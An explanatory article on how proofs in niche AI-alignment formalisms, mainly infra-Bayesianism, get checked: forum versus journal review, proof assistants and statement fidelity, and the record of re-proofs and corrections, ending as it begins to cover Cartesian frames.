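# Who can check the proofs in niche formalisms of AI alignment

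## What checking a proof involves when the mathematics is new

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems, including future systems more capable than people, pursue the goals people intend. Most of the work is experimental. In the smaller, theoretical part, researchers try to define exactly what an agent, a belief or a concept is, and to prove theorems about such things. Some of them have written their own mathematics to do this. A set of these definitions, together with the theorems that rest on it, is called a formalism. How far anyone should trust a formalism depends a good deal on who besides its authors has checked the proofs.

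### Why alignment researchers write new mathematics

Researchers usually develop new mathematics because existing theory excludes the case they care about. Learning theory, the mathematics of learning from data, gives its cleanest guarantees in the "realizable" setting, where one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment perfectly. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor and Vanessa (the posting names of Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy) point out that an AI acting in the real world is never in that setting. The world contains the AI itself, and perhaps even more complex agents, so no hypothesis that the AI could compute with will describe all of it. They knew of classical results for plain prediction that don't assume realizability, but they found few for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, so they began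 building a theory.

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single probability distribution of Bayesian theory with a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of distributions, and ranks an agent's policies by their worst expected outcome over that set. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent with a table in which the rows are the agent's options, the columns are the possible environments and the entries are the resulting worlds. His finite factored sets break a finite set of possible worlds into independent factors and use those factors to define which variables come before others in time. John Wentworth's research program on natural abstractions studies high-level concepts on which very different learners should converge, because these concepts summarize the information in one part of a system that is relevant to distant parts. Wentworth and David Lorell made this idea precise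 with natural latents. A latent is an unobserved variable that explains observed ones. Given a natural latent, two observables are nearly independent, and an observer can nearly learn the latent from either one alone.

### Forum posts and referees

Most of this mathematics first appeared as posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website that opened in 2018, and on LessWrong, the discussion site with which it shares a database. The forum's maintainers chose this format deliberately, arguing in *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* that immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", which is how they describe peer review, suit the field better than journals would. In 2021 some 50 to 100 members could post without review. Everyone else's submissions go into a queue, and the forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* promises a decision within three days,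 during which the text is already public on LessWrong. That decision determines only whether the post also appears on the Alignment Forum. Nobody is assigned to read the proofs, and votes don't record whether the voter read them.

A mathematics journal usually assigns one person to check a proof. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, who put the average time for refereeing a paper at eight to ten hours. Some recalled spending 50 hours on one paper, and one had done nothing else for six weeks. Referees rarely find an outright error that invalidates the result. Far more often they get stuck at a step and ask the author to fill it in, and occasionally the author then discovers that the step fails. The editors did not think that peer review makes a published theorem certain, and one said that it "adds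 a bit of certainty". A forum post therefore lacks only a fairly small check, in which one competent stranger agrees to spend a working day or more on the argument and writes a report that an editor will read.

Alignment researchers have tried to provide outside reviewers. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed forum posts themselves to see what peer review for the field might look like. The Alignment Journal is a more permanent attempt. It began inviting selected authors to submit in September 2026 and planned to open to everyone in October. Its acceptance criteria include accurate computations and correct proofs. Its announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, treats reviewers' attention as the scarce resource and proposes to pay reviewers, arguing that they otherwise have too little incentive to do the work. It also says that online forums are faster than journals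 but generally don't certify quality. Kosoy sits on the senior editorial board, which is sensible but also shows how small the pool of reviewers is, since the inventor of infra-Bayesianism is likely to be the person best able to judge a submission on it.

### Six ways to check a proof

In an independent check, someone who did not write a proof examines it without relying on the author's reasoning. Such checks differ greatly in what they can find, as an invented lemma shows. Suppose a paper states that if every two of three variables are independent, then all three are jointly independent, meaning that the probability of any combination of their values is the product of the separate probabilities. The lemma is false. It fails when the first two variables are the results of two fair coin tosses and the third records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, but the probability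 of heads, heads and a match is 1/4, while the product of the separate probabilities is 1/8.

Skimming is the weakest check. The reader judges whether the statement and the outline of the argument look right. This catches claims that clash with something the reader already knows, so a reader who has not seen the coin example will probably accept the claim it contradicts. Skimming also often involves trusting other people. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine research mathematicians and found that one of their strategies was to rely on the authority of others who had read the proof. This strategy fails if everyone relies on someone else and nobody has actually read the proof.

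Reading a proof line by line means checking what justifies each step. This catches algebraic slips, lemmas used outside their conditions, and hypotheses that disappear halfway through. For example, if a proof multiplies three probabilities together, a careful reader will look for the hypothesis that permits it and may find only an assumption of pairwise independence. But line-by-line reading misses steps that seem obvious to both author and reader. Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that when they referee, they instead look for the few places where the difficulty must lie, study those, and pass over whatever seems plausible.

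A numerical test computes both sides of the claim on examples, without checking the argument. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and found that their methods included reasoning from examples. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, count automatic search for counterexamples among the strengths of their system. Tests are good at exposing false statements, wrong constants and reversed inequalities. Testing the lemma on the two coins refutes it in a minute. But a test cannot find a bad step in the proof of a true theorem, and its value depends on the choice of examples. A program that drew random distributions over three variables would almost never produce one in which every pair is exactly independent, so it could run all night without testing the lemma.

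Re-derivation means closing the paper and proving the result again from the definitions. It is a stricter test than reading, because a reader can miss a gap that someone deriving the result would have to fill. Anyone who tried to derive a false lemma would fail and begin to suspect it. But if the author has explained a definition badly, the author and the checker may both prove the same wrong thing. A new proof by a different route can also support the theorem without exposing a flaw in the original argument, which matters if others copy the technique.

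When others use a false theorem, they eventually derive something absurd. One mathematician told Greiffenhagen about a doctoral student who presented an impossible result at the blackboard. The student's own computations were correct, but they relied on a published paper that contained a mistake. According to the interviewees, most errors are found when someone, often the author, applies a result or proves it another way. Errors in a paper nobody uses can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely. In a formalism with three or four active users, use by others amounts to the authors building on their own work, which does find errors but is hardly an independent check.

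Formalization, the last and strictest check, means translating the definitions, theorem and proof into the language of a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. An accepted proof has no gaps, but the theorem it proves may differ from the one the author intended.

The ranking is rough, since a lucky counterexample can disprove a lemma in a minute, even after several people have read it line by line. Ordinary published mathematics goes through some mix of these checks and still contains errors, though nobody knows the error rate well.

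### Why a new formalism costs more to check

Expert referees are fast because they know the field. One told Greiffenhagen that he opens a 70-page paper on a famous question at page 37, because he has thought about the problem and knows where the difficult part has to be. Others described noticing a small lemma that did not fit with earlier papers, or a method that everyone knew to be too weak for the theorem. All of these shortcuts rely on comparison with known results. A formalism that is a year old offers little to compare with, so the reader cannot tell which lemma is suspiciously strong or which page holds the difficulty, and has to check them all equally closely. The reader can still make one comparison, because a theorem about credal sets should reduce to ordinary probability when the set contains a single distribution. This check is useful, but it covers only the case that ordinary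 probability already handles.

The reader first has to learn the definitions. Diffractor and Vanessa warn that their sequence "requires loading a tower of novel concepts" and that nobody can read it in one sitting. In their introduction, they begin with sets of environments but find no good way to update such a set on new evidence. So they move to measures, which unlike probabilities need not add up to one, and pair each measure with a number for the reward expected in situations that did not occur. They then replace sets of environments with functions that take a policy and return a set of these pairs. The reader needs all of this to follow a proof three posts later. A later note on the same page calls the notation obsolete and sends newcomers to an exposition by Brittany Gelb instead. Forum members call a rewritten, easier account of someone else's technical work a distillation.

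Proofs in mathematics also leave out routine steps, which works only because specialists share a sense of what is routine. An author can write "it is easy to see that" for fifty readers who have all done the exercise. With a new formalism, the authors may be the only people who have done it, so an omission that would be harmless elsewhere can hide an error.

Finally, a referee gets less in return for checking a proof in a new formalism. Referees in an established field often want to understand the paper anyway, since its methods may help with other problems. Definitions that occur in one research program are useful mainly inside it. One of Greiffenhagen's editors thought that even in established fields, some papers have perhaps five people in the world who can follow every detail. According to *How to referee a math paper*, a referee cannot certify a proof without having already worked with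 all of its ideas. Rogers (2022) remarked in *Infrabayesianism*, on a discussion site for category theorists, that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could follow. Rogers also shared an advertisement for a job writing a textbook and exercises for one of them.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant avoids some of these difficulties because its checking does not depend on finding a reviewer who is interested in the subject. The user writes the definitions and the theorem in the program's language, then builds the proof with commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases". In Lean, now among the most widely used proof assistants, the commands produce a record of every inference, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that record against the rules of the logic. For a proof written in good faith, it does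 not matter whether the commands contain bugs or whether a person or an AI model wrote them, because the kernel rejects invalid inferences.

The reliability of the check therefore depends on the kernel, and researchers have worked to verify it. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved that the rules of the logic used by HOL Light, a proof assistant, never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. They then produced a version of the kernel and proved that it follows those rules. They did this inside another proof assistant, which must itself be trusted, and Gödel showed that such a logic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Kernels in use have also had bugs. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), published six days apart, each announce the repair of a flaw through which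 a malicious program could have made the kernel accept a proof of anything. An honest user is unlikely to hit such a flaw by accident.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict ways to check a proof. The simplest is to look for a pair of blue check marks in the editor, which show that the kernel has accepted the proof. The marks appear even if the proof depends on an earlier result that is unfinished, so the next check is a command that lists every axiom the proof relies on and exposes such gaps. A stricter check is to run the stored proof through the kernel again. The strictest uses a tool called comparator, which matches the theorem against a trusted file of statements and can submit the proof to several kernels written by different people. The manual recommends comparator for proofs that may be malicious, among which it includes AI-generated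 proofs that nobody has reviewed. For every check, it repeats that the result is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to what people take it to mean.

That correspondence is called statement fidelity, and no kernel can check it. In an invented two-line Lean example, u is an agent's payoff under its old policy and v is its payoff under a new one. The author wants to show that the new policy never does worse, meaning the gain v − u is never negative.

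```
theorem never_worse (u v : ℕ) : 0 ≤ v - u :=
  Nat.zero_le (v - u)
```

Lean correctly accepts this proof. But the claim the author intended is false, because it doesn't specify how the policies differ, and a fall in payoff from 5 to 3 refutes it. The mismatch comes from the symbol ℕ, which declares u and v to be natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The two lines therefore prove only that a natural number is at least zero. The proof would pass every rung of the ladder, but it would fail if ℕ were changed to ℤ, the integers.

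*Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) lists wrong types, omitted hypotheses and weakened conclusions as ways a formal statement can differ from its intended meaning. It recommends that people compare the riskier statements by hand with the original mathematics. Automating this comparison is hard. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that AI models can judge whether a formal statement matches its source, but that their verdicts come without a checkable proof. Having the machine prove that the statement and a trusted version imply each other is not enough, because any two statements that are both theorems trivially imply each other, whatever they are about. *Unit* (2026) adds that a formal proof the checker accepts need not be the proof in the text, so the written proof can still be wrong even when the theorem has been machine-checked.

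People who formalize their own field still find the division of labor worthwhile. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), on estimating models of dynamical systems from data, the researchers had an AI assistant help write the Lean code but compared each formal statement with the original result themselves. They could do so because they knew what the results were supposed to say. For a new formalism, that comparison takes the most work. A formal statement includes every definition it mentions. A theorem about prime numbers can use definitions from a library that thousands of other proofs have relied on, but a theorem about a new kind of object needs new definitions. If the conditions in one of those definitions contradict each other, nothing satisfies it, and Lean will accept any theorem that begins "for every object of this kind". Somebody has to read the definitions and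 understand their purpose to notice the problem.

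## Infra-Bayesianism: long proofs and few readers

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published the foundations of infra-Bayesianism in August 2020 after working together for five months. Since then, other people have explained the theory in interviews, videos and rewritten introductions, and one has reviewed it at length. Very little of this work visibly deals with the proofs.

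### Worst cases over sets of distributions

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which spreads its belief over a set of hypotheses about the environment. Realizability requires that one of these hypotheses be true. The learner can't meet this requirement by including every hypothesis because, as Brittany Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory rule out treating all environments as equally likely, or even treating them all as possible.

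Kosoy's solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. Diffractor and Kosoy give the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. A learner that cannot predict the remaining bits can still exploit that regularity. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every other bit is certain to be 0, whatever the rest are. Any mixture or limit of these distributions has the same property, so the set is convex and closed, which makes it a credal set.

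The agent judges each policy by its worst case over this set, as if an opponent, whom the authors call Murphy, picked the worst distribution. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect at least the worst-case payoff, and usually more. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, Kosoy traces the idea to imprecise probability, an older theory used mostly by decision theorists and economists.

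### Why the obvious update fails

The trouble starts when the agent learns something. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, as in the example Daniel Ellsberg made famous among economists in 1961. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Before one ball is drawn, the agent may take one of two bets, each of which pays 1 if it wins. The first wins if the ball is black or yellow, and the second wins if it is red or yellow. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 60/90 however many balls are black. If n balls are black, "red or yellow" wins with probability (90 − n)/90, which falls to 1/3 when n is 60. An agent that compares worst cases therefore takes "black or yellow".

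Now a reliable witness reports that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update a set of distributions is to update each one separately by Bayes' rule and look for the worst case again. "Black or yellow" can now win only if the ball is black, which has probability n/(30 + n). "Red or yellow" can win only if it is red, which has probability 30/(30 + n).

| Black balls in the urn | "Black or yellow", before | "Red or yellow", before | Black, after "not yellow" | Red, after "not yellow" |
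|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Worst case | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The guarantee for black has dropped to 0, since the urn may hold no black balls, while the guarantee for red is still 1/3. So the agent switches to red whenever it hears "not yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win. The agent's behavior is therefore equivalent to choosing "red or yellow" at the start, which is the bet it rejected. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

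The agent went wrong by forgetting the yellow balls. "Black or yellow" was safe because it paid on both colors, and fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. To preserve that trade-off, the agent has to store, for each n, the remaining weights without rescaling them (30/90 on red and n/90 on black) and the payoff it had expected from yellow, b = (60 − n)/90. It then adds b to each bet's score. Black scores n/90 + (60 − n)/90, which is 2/3 for every n. Red scores 30/90 + (60 − n)/90, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps its original bet.

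The same news leads to a different choice when the stakes are different. If neither bet paid anything on yellow, b would be 0 for every n, and red would beat black by 1/3 to 0 both before and after the draw. An infra-Bayesian update therefore depends on what the agent stood to gain in the cases it has ruled out. An ordinary Bayesian can ignore those cases because, with a single distribution, the payoff from them adds the same constant to every option.

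Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin that the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the agent earns 1 for naming the correct side and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, and when the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". An agent that always says "tails" expects 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. An agent that always names the correct side expects 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so the worst-case rule favors always saying "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can happen from there, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the rule no longer favors "tails".

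### Infradistributions and belief functions

An infradistribution is a set of pairs (m, b) like those stored for the urn, each made up of a measure m and a number b. For a payoff function f with values between 0 and 1, the infradistribution has the expected value

E(f) = inf [ m(f) + b ],

where m(f) is the total of f weighted by m, and "inf" takes the lowest value over all pairs in the set. A credal set is the special case in which every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0. Kosoy and Appel call that case crisp. Updating usually destroys crispness. In the urn with no black balls, for example, the remaining weights add up to only 1/3 and b is 2/3.

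Two different sets of pairs can give every f the same expected value. Treating them as different beliefs would be messy, so the theory enlarges each set with all the pairs that never change the lowest value. To make this work cleanly, it allows measures with some negative weight, provided that b is large enough to compensate, and the resulting pairs are called sa-measures. An infradistribution is a nonempty, closed, convex set of sa-measures that has already been enlarged in this way. In addition, the pairs that determine the lowest values must have no negative weights, E(f) must be uniformly continuous in f, and a payoff of 0 everywhere must have value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere must have value 1.

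The duality theorem justifies this by showing that every infradistribution corresponds to exactly one rule E that is concave, never falls when the payoffs rise, is uniformly continuous, and assigns constant payoffs of 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1. Ordinary probability distributions correspond to the rules that are also linear. So infradistributions generalize probability by weakening "linear" to "concave", as one would expect of a minimum over linear rules. Duality also makes checking easier, since a claim about sets that would take pages to prove can have a two-line proof in terms of E. In Appel's example, mixing several infradistributions and then applying a continuous map to the outcomes gives the same result as doing these steps in the other order. A direct proof for sets would require verifying every condition in turn.

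To add actions, infra-Bayesianism uses a belief function, which takes a policy, possibly an incomplete one, and returns a set of pairs over the histories that could follow. Belief functions are meant to cover problems in which the environment responds to the policy itself, such as Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The Nirvana trick does this by giving each possible environment a fixed prediction of the policy and promising the agent enormous reward if it ever acts otherwise. Murphy, who wants the agent to do badly, then avoids every environment in which the prediction is wrong.

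The 2020 introduction works through the coin update with numbers, but at least one commenter on the later posts asked for a worked example with a concrete prior and suggested one about the position of a train. The reply gave only the principle that an infra-Bayesian update differs from updating each distribution and generally turns a crisp infradistribution into one that isn't crisp.

### The proof posts of August 2020

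Kosoy and Appel separated the statements from the proofs. Two posts present the definitions and theorems, and five more hold the proofs. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, the site's index of posts on the subject, showed these figures in May 2026:

| Post | Estimated reading time | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 14 minutes | 111 | 62 |
| Basic inframeasure theory | 29 minutes | 41 | 20 |
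| Belief functions and decision theory | 39 minutes | 22 | 7 |
| Proofs 1.1 | 26 minutes | 8 | 0 |
| Proofs 1.2 | 14 minutes | 8 | 0 |
| Proofs 2.1 | 36 minutes | 8 | 0 |
| Proofs 2.2 | 46 minutes | 8 | 0 |
| Proofs 2.3 | 31 minutes | 8 | 0 |

The proofs would take 153 minutes to read at the speed of ordinary prose, and functional analysis takes longer. The later proofs are harder. The first two posts cover infradistributions, which are close to textbook objects. The other three cover belief functions, which have to meet nine conditions, plus two more for special types. The longest post proves that a belief function is determined by its values on policies that stop after finitely many steps, and equally by its values on complete policies. Appel has to verify nearly all the conditions twice, once in each direction, before proving the correspondence.

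The last post proves that updating a belief function gives another belief function of the same type. It takes a six-part proof to establish just one condition, that the values for incomplete policies agree with those for the policies that complete them. The general theorem on dynamic consistency, which covers the urn example, comes later in the same post, and its proof is mostly a rearrangement of equations. A checker who verified only that theorem would be assuming that the updated object is a valid belief function.

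Appel warned that the proof sections were hard and suggested that anyone who really wanted to read the three on belief functions ask for an invitation to a chat server where he could guide them. He and Kosoy also ran a group readthrough there. Questions asked on that server would not appear under the posts, so the zeros in the table do not prove that nobody read the proofs. The points are also hard to interpret because LessWrong gives more weight to votes from people with high scores of their own, so eight points may come from two or three voters.

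Besides these five proof posts, LessWrong lists two by Kosoy from 2021 and four by Gelb from 2025. None of the eleven had any comments in May 2026, even those that accompany widely discussed articles. Kosoy's 2021 article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world, had 115 points and 24 comments, while its two proof posts had 9 points each. If people were checking these proofs line by line, at least one of them would probably have asked about a step in public.

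High scores don't imply much reading either. In LessWrong's annual review of its older posts, one reviewer called Diffractor and Vanessa's sequence a favorite, "and I say this without actually understanding it". Another commenter gave up after four posts, came back later, and still could not explain what an inframeasure was. A third asked one of the field's founders for an opinion of the theory. This commenter wrote that it had received little discussion because very few people seemed able to evaluate it, but that those who did discuss it seemed impressed.

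### People who explained it and a critic

Most later readers set out to explain the theory. Daniel Filan interviewed Kosoy for AXRP (2021) to make the posts more digestible, and Adam Shimi wrote a summary in January 2021. Shimi thought the authors were good at supplying intuitions and blamed the difficulty on the theory's complexity. The job offer for someone to help communicate the theory appeared in March 2022, and more distillations followed. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), for example, introduces updating through the search for a lost smartphone. On LessWrong, the job offer has 130 points and a beginners' video series has 140, both more than the introduction to the theory itself. Later efforts included a bounty for an explanation in terms of game theory, a research prize and an online course.

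Writing a good distillation tests the definitions, because the writer has to restate them and get an example to work, but it rarely tests the proofs. Someone explaining credal sets to beginners can take the duality theorem on trust, and such explanations are usually meant to leave out the proof.

Appel wrote exercises that would have tested more, because anyone who solved them would in effect have reinvented a good part of the theory and re-derived its basic results. He reported in the discussion of Diffractor and Vanessa that feedback was sparse because giving useful feedback required working through all the exercises. He published a first part in September 2022, but LessWrong lists no second part.

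David Matolcsi was the most thorough critic. In February 2023 he published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* and a companion post of about the same length that compares the theory's performance guarantees with those of classical learning theory. The review received 109 points and nine comments, while the companion received nine points and four comments. In April he argued that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to the monotonicity principle, and that this is a problem. Under this principle, roughly, an agent can never prefer that fewer computations run, so it can't regard the existence of any computation as bad, even one that amounts to suffering.

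This kind of objection depends on the mathematics being right, because the unwelcome conclusion would not follow from a faulty derivation. Two years later Marcus Ogren published a non-monotonic version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, so people working on the theory evidently considered the monotonicity principle worth avoiding. Debate about whether the theory matters has also concerned its use more than its proofs, and checking proofs would not settle one such disagreement. A participant in a comment thread relayed Kosoy's guess that people will learn something useful about real AI systems by viewing them as approximations to infra-Bayesian agents. The participant was less sure, and could easily imagine that the first dangerous systems would not be very coherent.

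### Gelb's re-proofs

Brittany Gelb came closest to a public check of the 2020 proofs. Her *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) rebuilds the theory in five parts. For simplicity, only the fifth goes beyond the crisp case, which uses credal sets. Four parts have their own proof posts, and the August 2025 post identifies the 2020 results it reworks.

Her main target there is Proposition 5 of the original proofs, which establishes that an agent's best policy exists. This needs a proof because, when an agent has infinitely many policies, each one might be slightly worse than some other, so that none is best. The standard proof shows that the policies form a compact space and that the quantity to optimize varies continuously with the policy, because a continuous function on a compact space attains its best value.

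Gelb works with losses instead of payoffs, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. Each policy π determines a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories and a loss function g(π). Continuity is awkward to prove because both change at once as π_n approaches π. The original proof has three phases. Gelb's Lemma 5 covers the first, keeping the credal set Λ(π_n) fixed and replacing g(π_n) with g(π). The error vanishes because a continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous. Her Proposition 2 combines the other two phases. To show that the worst-case loss over Λ(π_n) does not fall below that over Λ(π) in the limit, she takes the worst distribution in Λ(π) and approximates it by members of the sets Λ(π_n), whose worst members are at least as bad. To show that it does not exceed the worst-case loss over Λ(π) in the limit, she takes the worst member of each Λ(π_n), extracts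 a convergent subsequence, and uses the fact that its limit belongs to Λ(π). Her Corollary 1 corresponds to the original Proposition 5.

She also reworks Proposition 12, the theorem that links optimality to learning. Policies learn a hypothesis if their regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, tends to zero as the agent becomes more patient. The theorem says that if some policies can learn every hypothesis in a countable collection, then any policies that are optimal for a prior over the whole collection also learn every hypothesis. Appel justified the first step in one sentence, saying that finitely many hypotheses carry almost all of the probability. Gelb writes this step out by cutting the sum after N hypotheses, so that the remaining ones carry less than ε/2 of the probability, and then choosing an agent patient enough to make the regret small on all of the first N at once.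 She gives a different argument for the rest of the theorem.

The two results deserve different weight as independent checks. Gelb notes that her proof of continuity uses the same ideas as the original, so it mainly tests whether those ideas hold up when written out in full, and they do. Her proof of the second half of Proposition 12 is closer to a re-derivation. Kosoy and Ogren both commented on her draft, so she was not entirely independent of the inventor. The re-proofs also cover only credal sets, not the sa-measures, the theorem about finite and complete policies, or the six-part argument about updating.

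### The corrections on record

Readers have found several slips in the 2020 posts, most of them small. One reader of the post on basic inframeasure theory reported the misspelling "sa-meaure" and an unclosed bracket. Later copies of the post still contain both. The posts also add the negative part of a measure where most mathematicians subtract it, which confused another reader. Appel agreed that he should probably change this but said that the proof pages were extremely slow to edit. The unusual sign convention does not make the proofs wrong if they all use it consistently, but it makes formulas easier to misread.

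Gelb's proofs also contain slips, but they have received no comments, so nobody has pointed the slips out there. In the proof of her first lemma, she defines the distance d between two histories as γ^t, where t is the time at which they first differ and γ is less than 1. A few lines later, she requires d to be at least a certain whole number plus one. She clearly means t, since no distance can be that large.

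Gelb's second slip is a small gap in her version of Proposition 12. She assumes that the regret on some hypothesis does not tend to zero, then treats it as tending to a positive number. The regret might instead oscillate forever, in which case the limit she uses does not exist. The theorem still holds because regret is never negative, so the average over all hypotheses is at least the regret on that hypothesis times its prior probability, and this product exceeds some fixed positive number infinitely often. Appel's shorter version avoids the problem by claiming only that the average does not tend to zero. The steps that Gelb expanded from the 2020 text turned out to be compressed but sound.

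One correction changed the definition of closeness between measures. The original definition used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares the totals that two measures give to functions of limited steepness. Appel later deleted it in a one-line edit, explaining that weak convergence, which uses all continuous functions, was the right concept. The two notions agree for probability distributions on a compact space, which is why Gelb can use the metric safely, but they can differ for signed measures. For example, suppose a measure has weight −k at a point and weight k at distance 1/k² from it. A function whose slope is at most 1 gives this measure a total of at most 1/k, so the measures converge to zero under the metric as k grows. But the square root of the distance from the point is a continuous function that gives each measure a total of exactly 1, so they do not converge weakly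 to zero. The edit leaves open whether any proof had relied on the old definition.

Neither the forum discussions of the 2020 posts nor Gelb's re-proofs revealed a false theorem. The one serious failure on record occurred before publication. Appel and Kosoy write that Appel had set out only to write up Kosoy's earlier posts on incomplete models. When the two worked through the details, the approach "didn't really work", and Kosoy then found the version that became infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel turned her proof sketches into proofs. So at least one person besides the originator worked through each theorem in detail, though that person was a coauthor.

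The lack of reported serious errors is better evidence for some parts of the theory than for others. At least one outside reader, and probably several, read the definitions of infradistributions closely, since someone noticed an unclosed bracket. If the duality theorem were false, one of the people who wrote exercises, distillations or further theorems about it would have had a fair chance of finding the problem. There is no comparable sign that outsiders have checked the conditions on belief functions. An error in the fourth part of the six-part argument could have gone unnoticed since 2020, and the lack of reports is only weak evidence against one.

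### Agreement with older mathematics

Independent work in mathematics supports some of the theory. Appel and Kosoy described their first three theorems as fairly elementary and probably already known, in more general form, in convex analysis. After developing the rule E, they discovered that Shige Peng had written a book on nonlinear expectations, which resemble it. A new definition is less likely to contain an unnoticed contradiction if it matches one that mathematicians have studied for years.

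The most useful match concerns updating. Kosoy remarked in a comment that the correct update rule had already appeared in a 1993 paper by the economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. They describe beliefs as rankings of actions, without measures or pairs, but she says the result is equivalent. In the urn example, someone following their rule compares two complete bets that pay the same amount on yellow and keeps that ranking after the news. Adding b does the same thing with numbers. Two pairs of researchers reached the same rule from different starting points, which is good evidence that it is the natural repair for the inconsistency. It is weaker evidence for the proofs, because Kosoy asserted the equivalence in a sentence without proving it. Gilboa and Schmeidler also did not have belief functions, so their rule does not confirm any theorem about them.

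Kosoy concluded from the match that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was its combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. That makes the learning results more important, and she found a link between these and existing work too. She noted that a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues on zero-sum games can be read as a regret bound for an infra-Bayesian decision process, with the opponent as Murphy.

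### Papers for learning theorists

Since 2024, Kosoy and Appel's program has also produced papers that more specialists can read. LessWrong links to one on linear infra-Bayesian bandits, which Kosoy announced in May 2024, and one on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory from April 2025. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying new ones against choosing the best found so far. Decision-estimation theory measures how hard such problems are by weighing how far a choice falls short of the best one against the information it yields. Hundreds of researchers know the standard techniques for both, so they can compare a new bound with familiar ones and notice if it seems too strong to be right.

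Kosoy had described bandit results of this kind in a comment. She found that total regret over n rounds grows roughly like √n in general, and roughly like log n when a suitably defined gap separates the best option from the others. Ordinary bandits have bounds of the same form. Her algorithm is also of a familiar type, in which the agent picks the option with the highest plausible value. An error that made the theory's guarantees far too strong would probably have produced a bound that no learning theorist would believe.

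But these results test only a narrow part of the 2020 work. The bandit bounds concern what Kosoy calls affine infradistributions, which are even more restricted than credal sets. She said she did not know how general a class the theory needs. She also doubted a commenter's suggestion that the update rule had been necessary for good guarantees, and thought that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. If she is right, the newer papers can succeed without relying on the long proofs about belief functions, so their success is little evidence of whether those proofs are correct.

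Both links lead to a preprint server, which screens submissions but does not referee them. LessWrong lists no journal or conference for either paper, so it is unclear whether a referee has checked them. The announcements drew six and four comments.

The index lists no machine-checked infra-Bayesian theorems either. A December 2025 post by Gelb has "Formalizing" in its title, but it states Newcomb-like problems in mathematical terms rather than translating proofs for a proof assistant. Because the index is a list of forum posts, it could easily miss a formalization kept in a code repository. Gelb's credal-set results would be a sensible place to start one, since they rest on standard theorems about compact spaces that are already in Lean's mathematical library. The duality theorem would be a more valuable second step. It requires two definitions of an infradistribution, one in terms of sets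 and one in terms of the rule E, to match exactly, so a mistake in translating either would probably make the proof fail.

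## Cartesian frames and finite factored sets: one checked by machine, one by readers

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, presented Cartesian frames on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020 and finite factored sets in 2021. Both formalisms have much shorter definitions than infra-Bayesianism, and a reader can test most of these definitions on very small examples. Their proofs received different kinds of checks. A researcher at DeepMind translated Cartesian frames for a proof assistant, while Garrabrant's later co-authors proved the main theorem of finite factored sets again.

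### An agent as a table

The forum sequence *Cartesian Frames* introduces a way to add a first-person perspective, with choices and uncertainty, to a set of possible worlds. A paper of the same name (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents part of the theory to philosophers. It defines a Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W as a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of possible environment states, and · is a function that maps an option a and a state e to a world a · e in W.

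Newcomb's problem can be written as a 2-by-2 frame. The agent may take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. Each cell is a world, labeled here by what the agent receives.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

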